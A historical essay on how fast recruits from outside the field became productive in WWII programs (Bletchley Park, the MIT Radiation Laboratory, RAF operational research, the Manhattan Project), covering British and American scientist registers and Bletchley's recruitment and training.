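# How fast wartime scientists and codebreakers recruited from other fields became productive

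## Four wartime programs and how to measure the speed of their recruits

During the Second World War, Britain and the United States staffed several of their most important technical programs with people who had never worked in the field. Physicists from particle-accelerator projects designed radar sets, classicists and mathematicians broke ciphers, botanists studied air defense, and Army draftees with some college science worked on the atomic bomb. Most had only a handful of specialists to learn from, and some had none. Anyone hoping to expand a young technical field quickly, such as research on the safety of artificial intelligence, will look for precedents, and these are among the best known. Ramp-up time is the time from a recruit's arrival to useful work, and it depends heavily on what one counts as useful.

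### The programs

Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London, was the wartime home of the Government Code and Cypher School, Britain's codebreaking agency. Its staff worked to read enemy radio messages, which anyone with a receiver could pick up but which the senders had enciphered. German operators relied heavily on Enigma, a machine that replaced each letter with another and changed the replacement at every keystroke. Sender and receiver set their machines identically, and the settings, or key, normally changed every day. Even when the staff knew how the machine worked, some of them had to recover the day's key, and others had to decipher the messages, translate them and judge what they meant before the information was out of date.

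The School's first staff moved into Bletchley on 15 August 1939. By January 1945, 8,995 people worked there and at its outstations, about three-quarters of them women. Many of the prewar codebreakers were linguists; Dillwyn Knox, one of the best, was a scholar of ancient papyri. Alastair Denniston, who ran the School, saw that it would also need trained mathematicians to work on machine ciphers. It had hardly any, and Peter Twinn came from Oxford only in February 1939.

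The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (the Rad Lab) developed radar. A radar set sends out a very short burst of radio waves and detects the echo. The delay gives the distance. Radio waves travel about 328 yards in a millionth of a second, so the echo from a ship 1,000 yards away, a round trip of 2,000 yards, returns after about six millionths of a second. The set sends the burst in a narrow beam, and the target lies in the direction the antenna points when the echo is strongest. *Radar*, the official American account by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, explains that for an antenna of a given size, the width of the beam is proportional to the wavelength. An airplane cannot carry a large antenna, so it needs a short wavelength to produce a narrow beam. Early British airborne sets used 1.5-meter waves, and 10-centimeter microwaves make the beam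 one-fifteenth as wide.

Until 1940 nobody could produce microwaves powerful enough for radar. The cavity magnetron, a compact British valve that solved this problem, reached Washington that September, and the Rad Lab opened in early November to build radar sets around it. No American had yet built a practical microwave radar, and the Army and Navy laboratories were busy getting longer-wave sets to troops and ships. The organizers turned to nuclear physicists, who knew high-frequency techniques from their work with accelerators. They signed up the core staff at a conference on applied nuclear physics that MIT hosted that autumn, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a later radar center that took on many Rad Lab staff. About thirty physicists were at work by mid-December 1940, and the lab had more than a thousand staff by the end of 1942. Staff numbers peaked at 3,897 in August 1945, including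 1,189 scientists and engineers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives a peak of 3,500, and MIT News' *RadLab evolves into modern RLE* gives nearly 4,000. The Joint Board dates a staff of almost 4,000 to early 1941, which must be a slip, probably for 1945.

Operational research, which Americans call operations research, is the scientific study of how armed forces carry out their operations, using records of past ones. In the late 1930s, the Royal Air Force (RAF) had a chain of coastal radar stations that measured an aircraft's distance to within a mile or two, but a single station could get the direction wrong by enough to misplace the aircraft by as much as twenty miles. In 1938 a small team under E. C. Williams at Bawdsey, the RAF's radar research station, got better positions from the same stations by working out how to combine their reports. The team found that the best basic method was to rely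 more on the distances than the bearings, drawing an arc on the map at the measured distance from each of two stations and placing the aircraft where the arcs crossed.

Robert Watson-Watt, who led the British development of radar, later wrote that he knew of no previous work that met his criteria for operational research. By that standard, there were no specialists to recruit. Outside Bawdsey's civilian staff, only two or three RAF officers understood radar, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). The first permanent operational research section started work at Fighter Command's headquarters in September 1939 under Harold Larnder, an engineer from Bawdsey, and by 1943 it had 63 scientific staff. Every RAF command eventually had a section, and the advice of Coastal Command's section on depth-charge settings became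 the field's best-known result. The US Navy set up its own group in 1942. The American Eighth Air Force, based in Britain, did the same later that year, and RAF Bomber Command's section trained the Eighth's analysts.

The Manhattan Project had to produce an atomic bomb, which meant making enough fissionable uranium or plutonium and designing a weapon that would set it off. The US Army created the Manhattan District to run the project in August 1942, and the design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, followed in 1943. Nearly 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak, but more than 90 percent of the money and most of the workforce went into building factories and producing fissionable material, so that figure is not very comparable with those for the other programs. Los Alamos had about as many scientific staff as the Rad Lab. Nobody had designed a nuclear weapon before. Chemists in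 Berlin had discovered fission only at the end of 1938, and by 1942 many of the physicists who understood it were already working on radar.

### Three ways to time a recruit

"Useful work" can mean at least three things. A recruit's *first useful task* is the first piece of work, however narrow, that someone else relied on. *Independent work* begins when the recruit can choose and solve problems without close supervision. The *first operational result* is the whole organization's first output that changed what forces in the field did or could do.

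Physicists at the Rad Lab completed their first useful tasks in under eight weeks. On 11 November 1940 they divided a radar set into components, such as transmitter tubes, antennas and receivers, and formed a group around each. On 4 January 1941 the assembled set, on an MIT roof, picked up echoes from the Boston skyline. By then the groups had built parts that the others depended on.

Independent work is harder to date. A fair marker is 31 May 1941, when one team made a radar antenna follow an aircraft automatically. The team's physicists had chosen that goal themselves, while the British and Canadian programs aimed to add microwaves to manual tracking. Reaching it took a little under seven months, which shows what a good team could do but is little guide to the average recruit.

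According to the Joint Board, the new microwave work produced no equipment for operational use during 1941. In April 1942, seventeen months after the laboratory opened, a squadron of B-18 bombers with handmade radar sets was hunting submarines off the American east coast. Nuclear physicists therefore took two, seven or seventeen months to learn radar, depending on the milestone used.

The seventeen months included much besides learning. In February 1944 the Navy asked for a radar that an aircraft could carry high enough to see over the horizon. The Rad Lab by then had more than three years of experience and a very large staff, but the first production system still took thirteen months, until March 1945. That system was much more complicated than the one in the B-18s, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that a good part of the original seventeen months was the time it takes even experienced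 people to design, build and install equipment.

The measure is also biased in the other direction, because a first operational result is the earliest success among everything an organization tried. The Rad Lab's top priority at its founding was a radar set for night fighters. On test flights in March 1941, its staff discovered that the experimental equipment was also very good at finding ships and submarines, and submarine-search radar reached the forces first. A particular result is therefore likely to take longer than the first success.

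### What the newcomers inherited

All recruits built on an *inherited core*, the methods, devices and experienced people that already existed when they arrived. A program with a large core can produce results early, while its recruits are still learning the work, so using the date of those results to measure the recruits' speed makes them look faster than they were.

Fighter Command's section, the clearest case, began in September 1939 and was useful almost at once. From October its members analyzed nearly every failure to intercept a daylight raid. One of them noticed that the tracks of low-flying German aircraft off the Thames estuary faded at places where the crews might be laying mines, and told the naval liaison officer in the next room. The Admiralty acted promptly and, according to the Air Ministry, got immediate results. The section seems to have needed a few months at most to become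 productive, but its founding members had come straight from Bawdsey, and some of its methods were older still. In 1936 a team of RAF officers and one scientist, B. G. Dickins, had started to work out how radar could guide fighters to bombers, which took them eighteen months to two years. Counting from 1936, the few months become more than three years. The Bawdsey team was too small to keep watch around the clock, so the section took on civilians after war broke out. These civilians were the true newcomers, and they learned beside people who had been doing the work since before the war.

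The core can also come from abroad, as it did when the Polish work on Enigma reached Bletchley five weeks before the war. The American operations research groups could copy British practice from their first day, so they are a better example of inheriting methods than of recruits becoming productive over time.

| Program | Start | First operational result | Months between | What the newcomers inherited |
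|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | August 1939 | April 1940: current Enigma messages from the Norwegian campaign | 8 | Prewar codebreakers; Polish work on Enigma |
| Operational research, RAF Fighter Command | September 1939 | By spring 1940*: likely minefields reported to the Admiralty | 7 at most* | Bawdsey's staff, methods and radar chain |
| MIT Radiation Laboratory | November 1940 | April 1942: bombers with microwave radar hunt submarines | 17 | The magnetron; British radar experience |
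| Manhattan Project | August 1942 | August 1945: atomic bombing of Hiroshima | 36 | Prewar nuclear physics; British and American research since 1939 |

\* Date rests on accounts that participants wrote after the war.

April 1940 is a generous date for Bletchley. Commanders in Norway could make little use of what the codebreakers read, and the first major naval battle that decrypts clearly influenced, off Cape Matapan in Greece, came in March 1941, nineteen months after the move. Using the later date would barely change the order of the rows. The intervals seem to follow how much each program had to build more closely than anything about its recruits. Deciphering a message or improving a plotting rule required no manufacturing, but the bomb had to wait for enormous plants to produce its material.

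### Who wrote the record

Most of what survives about these programs comes from people who took part in them and succeeded. DuBridge (1946), the Rad Lab's director, judged every Allied radar set far ahead of anything the enemy had in *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory*. Guerlac, the laboratory's own historian, wrote the fullest account of the American effort, *Radar in World War II*. The Air Ministry's history draws mainly on accounts that the research sections wrote about themselves after the war. These writers had the files and knew the work, so their dates for openings and deliveries are probably sound, but they had much less reason to write about recruits who never became good at the work. Accounts of Bletchley also depend on old memories, because the British government kept its work secret until the mid-1970s and many veterans first told their stories in public thirty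 years or more after the events.

The sample also has survivorship bias, because these four programs are famous because they worked. A group that recruited outsiders and had nothing to show when the war ended would have left few histories and would be left out of most comparisons. Averages over the famous programs will therefore tend to understate how long a new program should expect to take. The size of this bias is unknown, and measuring it would require a list of all the groups that the wartime governments started, including the failures.

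Few organizations recorded individuals' progress. They tracked headcounts and deliveries, but seldom noted when a recruit first did something that others could use. Bawdsey was a partial exception. Williams's team had to judge the skill of radar operators there, and found that RAF personnel who had observed for two or three hours a day over six months were more competent than the scientists, who had spent less time at it. This compares two groups at one moment, and operating a radar set is very different from research. To estimate when most other recruits first did a useful task and when they began independent work, historians have to rely on project dates or people's memories.

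## Listing scientists in advance: the British and American registers

Ramp-up time starts when a recruit arrives, after someone has found the recruit. Britain and the United States both tried to shorten the search by listing their scientists and engineers in advance. The British wanted to avoid repeating a mistake from the First World War, when they had made little use of specialists and had let well-qualified volunteers serve in the ranks. An official committee warned against this in 1922, but the government didn't take up the matter until 1934, when Sir William Dampier of Cambridge University complained that it had no plan for using graduates in a war. Talks with the universities then lasted another five years.

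### Britain's Central Register

Collecting names went faster than planning. In May 1938 university vice-chancellors invited teachers and researchers to offer their services. The Munich crisis that September, when war with Germany looked close, brought many more volunteers, and the Ministry of Labour set up a Central Register to list them. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, and the professional bodies for chemists, physicists and engineers agreed to write to their members. In May 1939 the Treasury told government departments to fill their professional and technical vacancies from the register.

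Ten weeks into the war, the Minister of Labour, Ernest Brown, told Parliament that the register held 79,268 names and that departments had selected 1,145 people (1.4 percent) from it since the war began (Hansard, 1939). They had earmarked another 2,169 before the war. Sir Percy Harris, a Liberal member, suggested that this was a small result when so many departments were expanding. Brown replied that the register was not meant to find people jobs. Most people on it were already in work, and the ministry knew of only 2,746 who were unemployed or whose jobs the war threatened.

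That is a fair defense of the low percentage, but the register also worked badly. Its staff had experience classifying industrial trades and could not easily judge a scientist's qualifications. The form did not ask for a salary, so they could not tell whether a "manager" earned £500 a year or £5,000. Employers often described their vacancies vaguely. Panels of specialists from the professional bodies took over choosing candidates. This improved the matches but was slow, and somebody still had to ask whether each candidate could leave his job.

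In July 1940 the government made registration compulsory for engineers, chemists, physicists and quantity surveyors. By March 1944 the register had more than 135,000 people in these professions, and nearly 40,000 others, including mathematicians, had joined voluntarily (Hansard, 1944). Compulsion made the list more complete, but when it held 28,423 scientists, Brown's successor, Ernest Bevin, told Parliament that practically all of them had work (Hansard). He described the task as moving the best-qualified people who could be spared.

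### Snow's interviewers and one mathematician

A card file was not enough to move people into new jobs, so in September 1940 the ministry appointed technical officers who knew the scientific world well enough to discuss a vacancy with an employer and judge the candidates in person. C. P. Snow, a Cambridge physical chemist and novelist, was the ministry's technical director from 1940 to 1944. The officers soon had to travel outside London to visit firms and persuade scientists and their employers to agree to transfers. They also interviewed science students at their universities before the students finished their courses, and provisionally assigned each student to the armed forces, a government department or industry.

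Edward Simpson, a mathematics graduate of Queen's University Belfast, described going through this system in a 2012 interview, Bletchley Park's *Dr Edward and Mrs Rebecca Simpson, née Gibson*. By then universities automatically referred graduates in relevant subjects to the register, which is probably how Simpson got onto it. Snow and his deputy, Harry Hoff, interviewed him in London. A few weeks later, in about September 1942, the Admiralty called him to a second interview with Frank Birch, the head of Bletchley's Naval Section, and the mathematician Philip Hall. After a few more weeks he went to Bletchley, where the head of the Italian naval section interviewed him again and put him to work.

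The whole process took perhaps two months. Snow's office decided which establishment should see Simpson, and Bletchley made the final choice. About a year after he arrived, Simpson was leading a team on a major Japanese naval cipher, which is a reasonable sign that he was working independently. That figure comes from one successful recruit recalling events seventy years later, so it is not an average.

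### Reserved occupations and students

Finding scientists was of little use if the army called them up first. The Schedule of Reserved Occupations exempted people in listed jobs from military service if they were above the age stated for their job. Scientists below that age could be called up unless they obtained a deferment, and from early 1942 District Manpower Boards decided most applications. Before rejecting a scientist's application, a board had to consult the Central Register, whose staff could advise leaving him where he was, moving him to another laboratory or giving him a post in the forces that used his training. This check became more valuable as the war went on, because the boards rejected 10 percent of all applications in 1942 and more than 21 percent in the last sixteen months of their full-scale work.

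The government also steered students towards the subjects it needed. Science and engineering students could get deferments to finish shortened courses. Arts students had less and less time to study as the call-up age fell, and in October 1942 the government stopped deferring them, except for short postponements for examinations. From 1941 it offered state bursaries that paid all the fees and living costs of students in chosen technical subjects. In the first year it set aside half of the bursaries for radio, 40 percent for engineering and 10 percent for chemistry. About 2,000 bursars started in October 1941, and more than 6,000 students had won bursaries by the end of the scheme.

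Bursaries were a slow way to get radar engineers. Officials had hoped to withdraw some radio students after one year, but many of those at Cambridge needed three years to reach a sufficient standard. The government settled on a limit of two years and three months, so a student who began in October 1941 and studied for the full period finished around the end of 1943. By contrast, 4,230 people who already had a basic engineering certificate took a six-month full-time course that replaced two years of part-time study.

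Training telecommunications specialists earlier would have helped. In the autumn of 1939 the chairman of the register's electrical engineering committee warned that Britain would run short of them. The ministry compared this warning with the departments' estimates of their current needs and did nothing. By the summer of 1940 the shortage was acute, and there were few qualified radar engineers on the register or off it. The register listed only existing specialists, so it could not make up for the lost year of training.

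### The American National Roster

The United States began later and built a more elaborate system. The Civil Service Commission and the National Resources Planning Board started the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel in the summer of 1940, with Leonard Carmichael, the president of Tufts College, as director. Carmichael (1941) explained how it worked in *O cadastro americano do pessoal científico e especializado*, a Portuguese translation of an article for personnel administrators.

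The staff took names and addresses from the membership lists of professional societies and looked for non-members as well. Each person received a general questionnaire about age, citizenship, education, jobs and military status, and at least one technical checklist. The checklists covered about fifty fields, and the one for chemistry divided the subject into 191 specialties. People marked those in which they were most competent, and clerks turned the answers into numbers and punched them onto five 80-column cards. Machines could then sort the cards by any combination of answers. Carmichael's example was a radio physicist from a certain age group and region who specialized in ultra-short waves and electronics, had good German and Spanish, knew French research methods and held a reserve commission. The Roster had committees of eminent specialists for choices that the cards could not settle.

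By April 1941 the Roster's staff had contacted nearly 200,000 people, and 92 percent of the questionnaires sent to physicists had come back. *Scientists in Uniform, World War II* (Delo, 1948), a report for the US Army, puts the Roster's eventual size at about 400,000 people, not all of them scientists. The number who got jobs through it is much less certain. Carmichael described searches for explosives chemists and for physicists trained in aerodynamics as daily work, but did not say how many people agencies then hired. The enrollment figures show that scientists were willing to fill in the questionnaires, but they are weak evidence that the questionnaires sped up mobilization.

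### Registers against acquaintance

The Roster came too late for the first American programs. According to Carmichael, it was only an idea in August 1940 and was ready to serve the defense agencies in December. By then the Rad Lab had recruited its core staff at the MIT physics conference. The British register was nearly a year old when war broke out, so timing does not explain why Bletchley still recruited from private lists of university dons.

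Laboratory heads had good reasons to start with people they knew. They could learn in an afternoon's conversation whether a colleague was good, willing and available, while the register's staff had to find out each separately. Quality mattered most. Baxter (1968) wrote in *Scientists Against Time*, the official history of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), that "One outstanding man will succeed where ten mediocrities will simply fumble." A punched card could show that a physicist had worked on electronics, but it was a poor guide to whether he was outstanding.

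The cards also recorded only what people already knew, while the new programs needed people who could learn an unfamiliar subject. Carmichael's imaginary search would have turned up specialists in short-wave radio. But the Rad Lab filled up with nuclear physicists, and a search for radar experience might have missed most of them.

In the United States, much of the hiring did not require a list of individuals. OSRD, which Vannevar Bush directed, did much of its research through contracts with universities, which let many scientists work in their own laboratories beside colleagues they already knew. Carnegie Science reports an estimate that more than two-thirds of the country's physicists were working under Bush at one point. In a field that small, a few well-connected professors could probably reach most of the people worth recruiting.

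Nobody seems to have recorded how many people were hired by each route or how well they did, which a proper comparison would require. The dates and the early British numbers suggest that the registers contributed little to the first year of mobilization in either country.

The case for the registers is stronger in the later years. Simpson said that the names Snow, Hoff, Birch and Hall meant nothing to him when he met them. He was a new graduate from Belfast, outside the Cambridge circles in which Snow and Hall moved, and recruiters relying on acquaintance alone could easily have missed him. By 1942 the well-known people already had war work, and those still to be found were mostly young and unknown. The technical officers' visits to universities suited the task of finding them much better than the original card file had suited the needs of 1939.

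The other claim is that registers kept scientists out of the infantry. According to Hansard (1946), when a member of Parliament asked that year whether the British register had been worth its cost, the minister, George Isaacs, pointed to its part in dividing scientists between the forces and other national service. Germany, by contrast, drafted scientists by the thousand. It released several thousand to its laboratories in 1943, which Baxter judged too late to have much effect.

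The American experience suggests that listing scientists does little by itself to prevent their skills from being wasted. Delo's report drew on a survey of 15,157 scientists and engineers who had served in uniform. The forces made poor use or no use of the technical skills of 48.1 percent of those drafted, compared with 22.7 percent of those commissioned directly from civilian life. The Roster had many thousands of cards, but the draft had no special procedure for scientists, and the interviewers at reception centers seldom had any scientific training. The War Department did not set up a Technical Detachment for scientists in the ranks until September 1944. By April 1947, the detachment had assigned about 2,000 of them to technical duties.

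These percentages need some care because only about half of the questionnaires came back, and engineers and psychologists rated their own treatment. The survey also doesn't measure the rate of misuse among scientists in general, because most stayed civilians. Only 9.8 percent of the physicists who replied had served in uniform, compared with 42.7 percent of the civil engineers. Much of the credit for keeping researchers in their laboratories probably belongs to the administrators who, as Delo complained, spent valuable time arguing for deferments. In Britain the boards had to consult the register before they rejected a scientist, and that legal requirement probably mattered more than the quality of the list.

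### What a register has to record

The British form's missing question about salary was part of a general problem. Degrees and job titles do not show how much responsibility someone has carried. A register also needs to record who employs the person now, whether the employer could manage without them and who can vouch for their work. Some of this information has to come from other people. In November 1950, during the Korean War, the American Institute of Physics' *Emergency Use of Manpower* proposed supplementing voluntary questionnaires with information from employers, universities and scientific societies. It also proposed a national board with the power to assign scientists of draft age to the armed forces and to get scientists released from them.

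Even a good entry goes out of date when the person changes jobs, and in wartime people also change fields. Someone listed as a nuclear physicist in 1940 could be an experienced radar designer by 1943. Updating the entries costs money every year, even when there is no emergency. The Roster's staff had agreed to process the questionnaires for Delo's survey, but a budget cut in 1947 stopped them after 26,000. A year later, Delo called the lack of an accurate catalog of scientists a serious obstacle to planning and proposed that the scientific societies keep one, since they knew their own fields best.

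The government adopted a version of this idea. The National Science Foundation (1953) described a new register for which the societies would collect the records and send replacement cards when details changed. The foundation did not intend to use the register to place people in jobs. According to *Some results of the 1962 physics roster* (Barisch, 1964), the register had by then become more valuable as a source of statistics than as a pool of skilled people for emergencies, which was its original purpose.

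## How Bletchley Park chose its codebreakers

Bletchley began the war with its own list of people to call up. Many of the School's senior staff had been codebreakers in the First World War, several of them in Room 40, the Admiralty's codebreaking office. Room 40's founder, Sir Alfred Ewing, had been a professor at Cambridge and used his contacts there to find young men who were good at languages. Some of his recruits later returned to university posts, where they could look out for suitable people in case of another war. *'Bright chaps for hush-hush jobs'*, Christopher Smith's 2018 study of the School's records and veterans' accounts, quotes Denniston as writing that they "knew the type required". One of these recruits, Frank Adcock, professor of ancient history at Cambridge, searched the lists of staff and students at both Oxford and Cambridge before the war, according to Churchill College's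 *Cambridge Alumni*.

The School preferred young men with first-class degrees from those two universities. In 1937 it turned down a 33-year-old applicant as too old, because it thought older people were too rigid to learn the work. Degree subject mattered less. Denniston wrote in 1938 that a mathematical mind was probably the most suitable, but that several classicists were among his ablest staff. The School hardly tested anyone. Josh Cooper, who joined in 1925, sat an entrance exam of word puzzles and easy arithmetic, but he did not think the School ever used it again.

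### Denniston's list

In 1937 and 1938 Denniston toured the two universities himself. He dined with the fellows of several colleges, and a number of them promised to attend a training course, according to Cooper's recollection, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Alastair Denniston*. Gordon Welchman, a Cambridge mathematician, agreed in 1938 to do secret work if war came. He attended training sessions in London in March 1939 and reported to Bletchley on 4 September, the day after Britain declared war. Alan Turing attended one of the first courses and then went to meetings where Dillwyn Knox discussed his progress on Enigma.

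These sessions were too short to teach much codebreaking, but Cooper thought it would be hard to exaggerate their importance. They brought in mathematicians drawn to the Enigma problem, while most of the permanent staff had trained in the humanities. They also gave a few people a head start. Turing had been thinking about Enigma for months before he arrived, so counting from September 1939 overstates how quickly he learned.

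Soon after the war began, Denniston told the Treasury that he had been calling up "men of the Professor type" for some days, at £600 a year. He could hire them almost at once only because he had spent the previous two years preparing a list of candidates.

### Welchman's students and the chess players

Welchman recruited several of his own students, whose ability he already knew. John Herivel and David Rees had studied mathematics at his college, Sidney Sussex. He had supervised Joan Clarke in geometry, and she arrived in June 1940. Keith Batey came from Trinity College after finishing his mathematics degree that month. Most of them joined Welchman in Hut 6, which worked on German army and air force Enigma. Clarke went to Turing's section, Hut 8, which worked on naval Enigma.

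Welchman also hired Stuart Milner-Barry, a strong chess player with a degree in classics and philosophy, who took over from him as head of Hut 6 in March 1944. Hugh Alexander, the British chess champion of 1938, became head of Hut 8. Sugarman's *World War II* records a staff joke that the School's initials, GCCS, stood for "Golf Club and Chess Society". Two of the handful of chess players became section heads, which is a good result but weak evidence that chess skill predicts codebreaking skill, because both men were also Cambridge graduates with friends at Bletchley, and nobody seems to have hired good chess players who lacked those advantages.

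Undergraduates came in the same way. Harry Hinsley, a history student at Cambridge, said that Denniston recruited him and 20 others within two months of the outbreak of war. Some colleges soon had sizable groups at Bletchley. *Archive of the month*, from Jesus College, Cambridge, quotes a letter in which the college's senior tutor noted that there were "quite a collection of Jesus people there".

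### Beyond Oxford and Cambridge

Nigel de Grey, a Room 40 veteran who helped run Bletchley, wrote in 1949 that direct contact with universities and schools had produced the original 60 "high-grade" people and many more later. But he said this approach brought diminishing returns as men and women joined the services, and clashed with national recruiting as the national system became more methodical. Christopher Smith thinks de Grey was referring to the extension of conscription in December 1941, which seems reasonable.

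By October 1941 Bletchley was short of people, and that month Turing, Welchman, Milner-Barry and Alexander wrote to Winston Churchill to complain that nobody in Whitehall understood how urgent their requests were. Churchill ordered his chief of staff to give them all they wanted with "extreme priority". The staff grew from about 200 in September 1939 to 1,576 in March 1942. Recruiters searched other universities, the civil service and the armed forces, and took people like Edward Simpson from the Central Register. By June 1942 about 37 percent of the staff wore uniform, though many were effectively civilians. Asa Briggs, later a well-known historian, joined the army as a private straight from Cambridge in 1941 and was at Bletchley the next year.

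Some candidates did not want the job because they could not find out what it was and it looked like a way of avoiding the fighting. In April 1943 the Ministry of Labour told its officials to put forward anyone with the right qualifications, willing or not, and to use emergency powers if necessary to make them attend an interview.

### The *Daily Telegraph* crossword

The best-known story about Bletchley's recruiting dates from January 1942. Readers had complained to the *Daily Telegraph* that its crossword was too easy, and the chairman of a London club offered £100 to charity if anyone could solve one in 12 minutes. The editor, Arthur Watson, held a contest in the newsroom. Twenty-five people took part and five finished in time, according to The Gale Review's *Cracking the Enigma Code* (2016), which draws on the newspaper's archive. The judges disqualified the fastest for misspelling a word.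 The best of the four remaining winners took just under eight minutes. The newspaper printed the puzzle on 13 January.

Accounts of recruitment from the crossword test disagree. Futility Closet's *Audition* (2019) reports that Bletchley hired "several" of the people who finished, while The Gale Review reports that it hired all four winners. Michael Smith (1998), a historian of Bletchley, wrote that the authorities contacted every participant. The only recruit about whom any of them gives details is Stanley Sedgewick, who failed the test because he was one word short when the bell rang. Several weeks later he received a letter inviting him to see a Colonel Nichols "on a matter of national importance". Nichols ran the branch of military intelligence that dealt with Bletchley. Sedgewick passed the interview, trained at Bedford and went to work on German weather codes.

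The evidence that the government arranged the contest is even weaker. Michael Smith wrote that somebody asked the newspaper to organize it, but also that military intelligence noticed the readers' letters and saw a source of talent. The Gale Review finds the newspaper's prominent coverage suspicious but has no supporting document. The letters and the £100 offer are enough to explain the contest, and an officer who read about it could easily have decided to write to the contestants.

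The crossword winners were too few to support the claim in Oxford University Press' *Clues, code-breaking, and cruciverbalists* that crosswords played an "important role" in recruitment. If all four went to Bletchley, they made up about 0.25 percent of the staff in March 1942. Most of the staff were not codebreakers, so it is fairer to compare the winners with the people who worked on intercepted messages. In the blog post *Personnel Security at Bletchley Park* (2022), Sigint Historian, a former historian of GCHQ, the School's successor, guesses that these were at most 15 percent of the staff, or about 240 people at that date. The four winners would have been less than 2 percent of them.

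Many codebreakers enjoyed crosswords, which probably helped spread the legend that crosswords were used to recruit them. In Bletchley Park's *Robin Boyd*, a 2013 interview, Boyd remembered colleagues who could solve the *Times* crossword on the train without writing anything down. He did not remember anyone asking about crosswords at his recruitment interview, though the interviewer did ask what music he liked.

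### Learning at the desk

Between the wars John Tiltman, who later became the School's chief cryptanalyst, learned from Ernst Fetterlein, who had held that position under the Russian tsar. Fetterlein gave him hints on how to recognize and attack types of cipher, but no formal training. According to the NSA, Tiltman was the only person in an office of six or seven whom Fetterlein took the time to teach.

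Recruits in the first months of the war learned in much the same way. Spartacus Educational's *Francis Harry Hinsley* recounts that Phoebe Senyard, who had worked for the School since the early 1920s, showed Hinsley how to sort German naval signals. She remembered how delighted he was when he began to recognize the different types. Sorting was useful as soon as he could do it reliably, so he may have done useful work within days, but no date is recorded.

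The cases with good dates are closer to independent work. Herivel arrived in late January 1940 and thought of a way to find part of the Enigma settings. Hut 6 first used it successfully around 10 May, about three and a half months after he arrived, in a break generally credited to Rees. Herivel must have had the idea earlier, so he was doing original work sooner than that. Welchman, who like Herivel was not an average recruit, took under four months to produce a plan for expanding the work on Enigma, and his superiors approved it.

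### The course at Bedford

By 1942 some new codebreakers trained at an inter-service school in Bedford, which also ran courses in Japanese. Donald Morgan took the codebreaking course in about May or June 1943 and described it in a letter (Morgan 1995). The class of about seven students started with simple substitution, in which each letter always stands for the same other letter. They went on to Playfair, a cipher that replaces letters in pairs, then a long additive code called "Bardia", and finally an introduction to machine ciphers. They mostly worked alone, though two or three people worked together on Bardia. Two officers usually saw each student about twice a day to check progress and give subtle hints.

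With an additive code, the sender looks up each word in a codebook to get a group of digits, then adds further digits to it without carrying. Codebreakers looked for a "depth", two or more messages that used the same stretch of added digits. For example, if the sender adds 5678 to the code groups 1234 and 4321, they become 6802 and 9999. Subtracting the first from the second, digit by digit and without borrowing, gives 3197, which is also the difference between the original groups. The added digits have cancelled out, so the codebreaker can start work on the codebook.

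Boyd, a classics student from Trinity College Dublin, began the course at the Bedford school in September 1943. An acquaintance already at Bletchley had told him about the job, and the school took a couple of the ten or so people it interviewed with him. He studied for about three months, using a handbook whose exercises, once solved, gave messages about Rommel in the desert. In early January 1944 he started work at Bletchley's London branch on messages that included telegrams from the Free Dutch, so his first useful task came at least three months after he arrived, and perhaps much later. He remembered working through one night until he solved a message at five in the morning, but he never learned whether anyone had used his results.

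Training was a mixture of organized courses, learning on the job and recruits working things out for themselves, according to Bletchley Park's podcast *Learning the Ropes* (2024). In Max Newman's section, which used machines against the German high command's teleprinter cipher, a good core of staff could largely take the place of a course. The *General Report on Tunny* (2001), the section's wartime history, gives the background of all 29 of its cryptographers. Twelve of the 13 who joined before August 1944 had done codebreaking before, but only three of the 16 who came later had, and six of those 16 were under twenty.

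By then the newcomers had plenty of people to learn from. They worked with different colleagues each week, took turns at research and routine jobs, and discussed new methods at a weekly "Tea Party", according to the part of the history on the Codes and Ciphers website. The section's machine operators, who came from the Women's Royal Naval Service, had up to a fortnight's training, took a written test and were then given a fixed job. They probably did their first useful task within about two or three weeks, but it was much narrower than the newcomers' work.

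### Was acquaintance a good way to choose?

Hinsley considered Denniston's recruiting a major contribution to Bletchley's success, and Bletchley Park's *Alastair Denniston* calls it perhaps Denniston's greatest. A wartime American history, available on Codes and Ciphers, gives the supply of top mathematics students from Cambridge and Oxford as one of the main reasons for the success of Newman's section. However, Hinsley was one of Denniston's recruits, and none of these sources compares the recruits with people from elsewhere.

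The School had good reason to hire through friends, because advertising for codebreakers would have revealed something about its plans to the Germans. Peter Calvocoressi, a senior intelligence officer at Bletchley, recalled that recruiters could not say exactly what they wanted, but "between friends and over a glass of sherry enough would be conveyed". Hiring through friends was probably also the fastest way to find the few dozen able people the School needed at once in 1939.

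The School's limited search elsewhere is much harder to defend. In 1938 Denniston was reluctant to tell London University about vacancies, partly because three or four of the candidates it had last supplied were unsatisfactory. That is a very small sample for judging a university. Bletchley could also test strangers when it had to. Engineers who maintained its machines recalled taking a difficult exam or a practical test with the equipment. A similar test for codebreakers, with a cover story to hide its purpose, might have found good people whom no Cambridge don had met.

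The Open University's *The Bletchley Park connection* (2023) notes that the people this method brought in also tended to be upper-class. About three-quarters of the scholarships at Oxford and Cambridge went to pupils from Britain's private "public schools". Recruiting through men's colleges also shut out many women. For one post before the war, Denniston did not write to the women's colleges because he already had one good female candidate inside the School. As late as August 1942, the specification for three senior Italian translators included "men (if possible)".

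The women Bletchley did hire often had low job grades and low pay. Before the war Denniston had Treasury approval to hire senior staff at £600 a year, and young women with graduate-level knowledge of two languages at £3 a week, about a quarter as much. In August 1940 Knox complained that Margaret Rock, whom he ranked fourth or fifth best of all the Enigma staff, was "entirely in the wrong grade". Christopher Smith finds that very few of the thousands of women at Bletchley worked in codebreaking or translation. He may be underestimating the number in translation, because the British Academy (2015) thinks young women filled most of the posts that required German. But Knox's complaint suggests that Bletchley was underusing able women it had already hired, as well as failing to look for more.

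The last argument for the practice is that it brought in people who could keep a secret. Batey recalled that the first two girls the School employed were daughters of Denniston's golf partners, who could be relied on not to talk. This can hardly be literally true, since women were half of the School's staff in 1919, but the reasoning was common. In 1980 Calvocoressi still credited the staff's upper-middle-class background with keeping the secret until 1974. Class is a poor explanation, because thousands of clerks, mechanics and servicewomen from other backgrounds kept it just as long.

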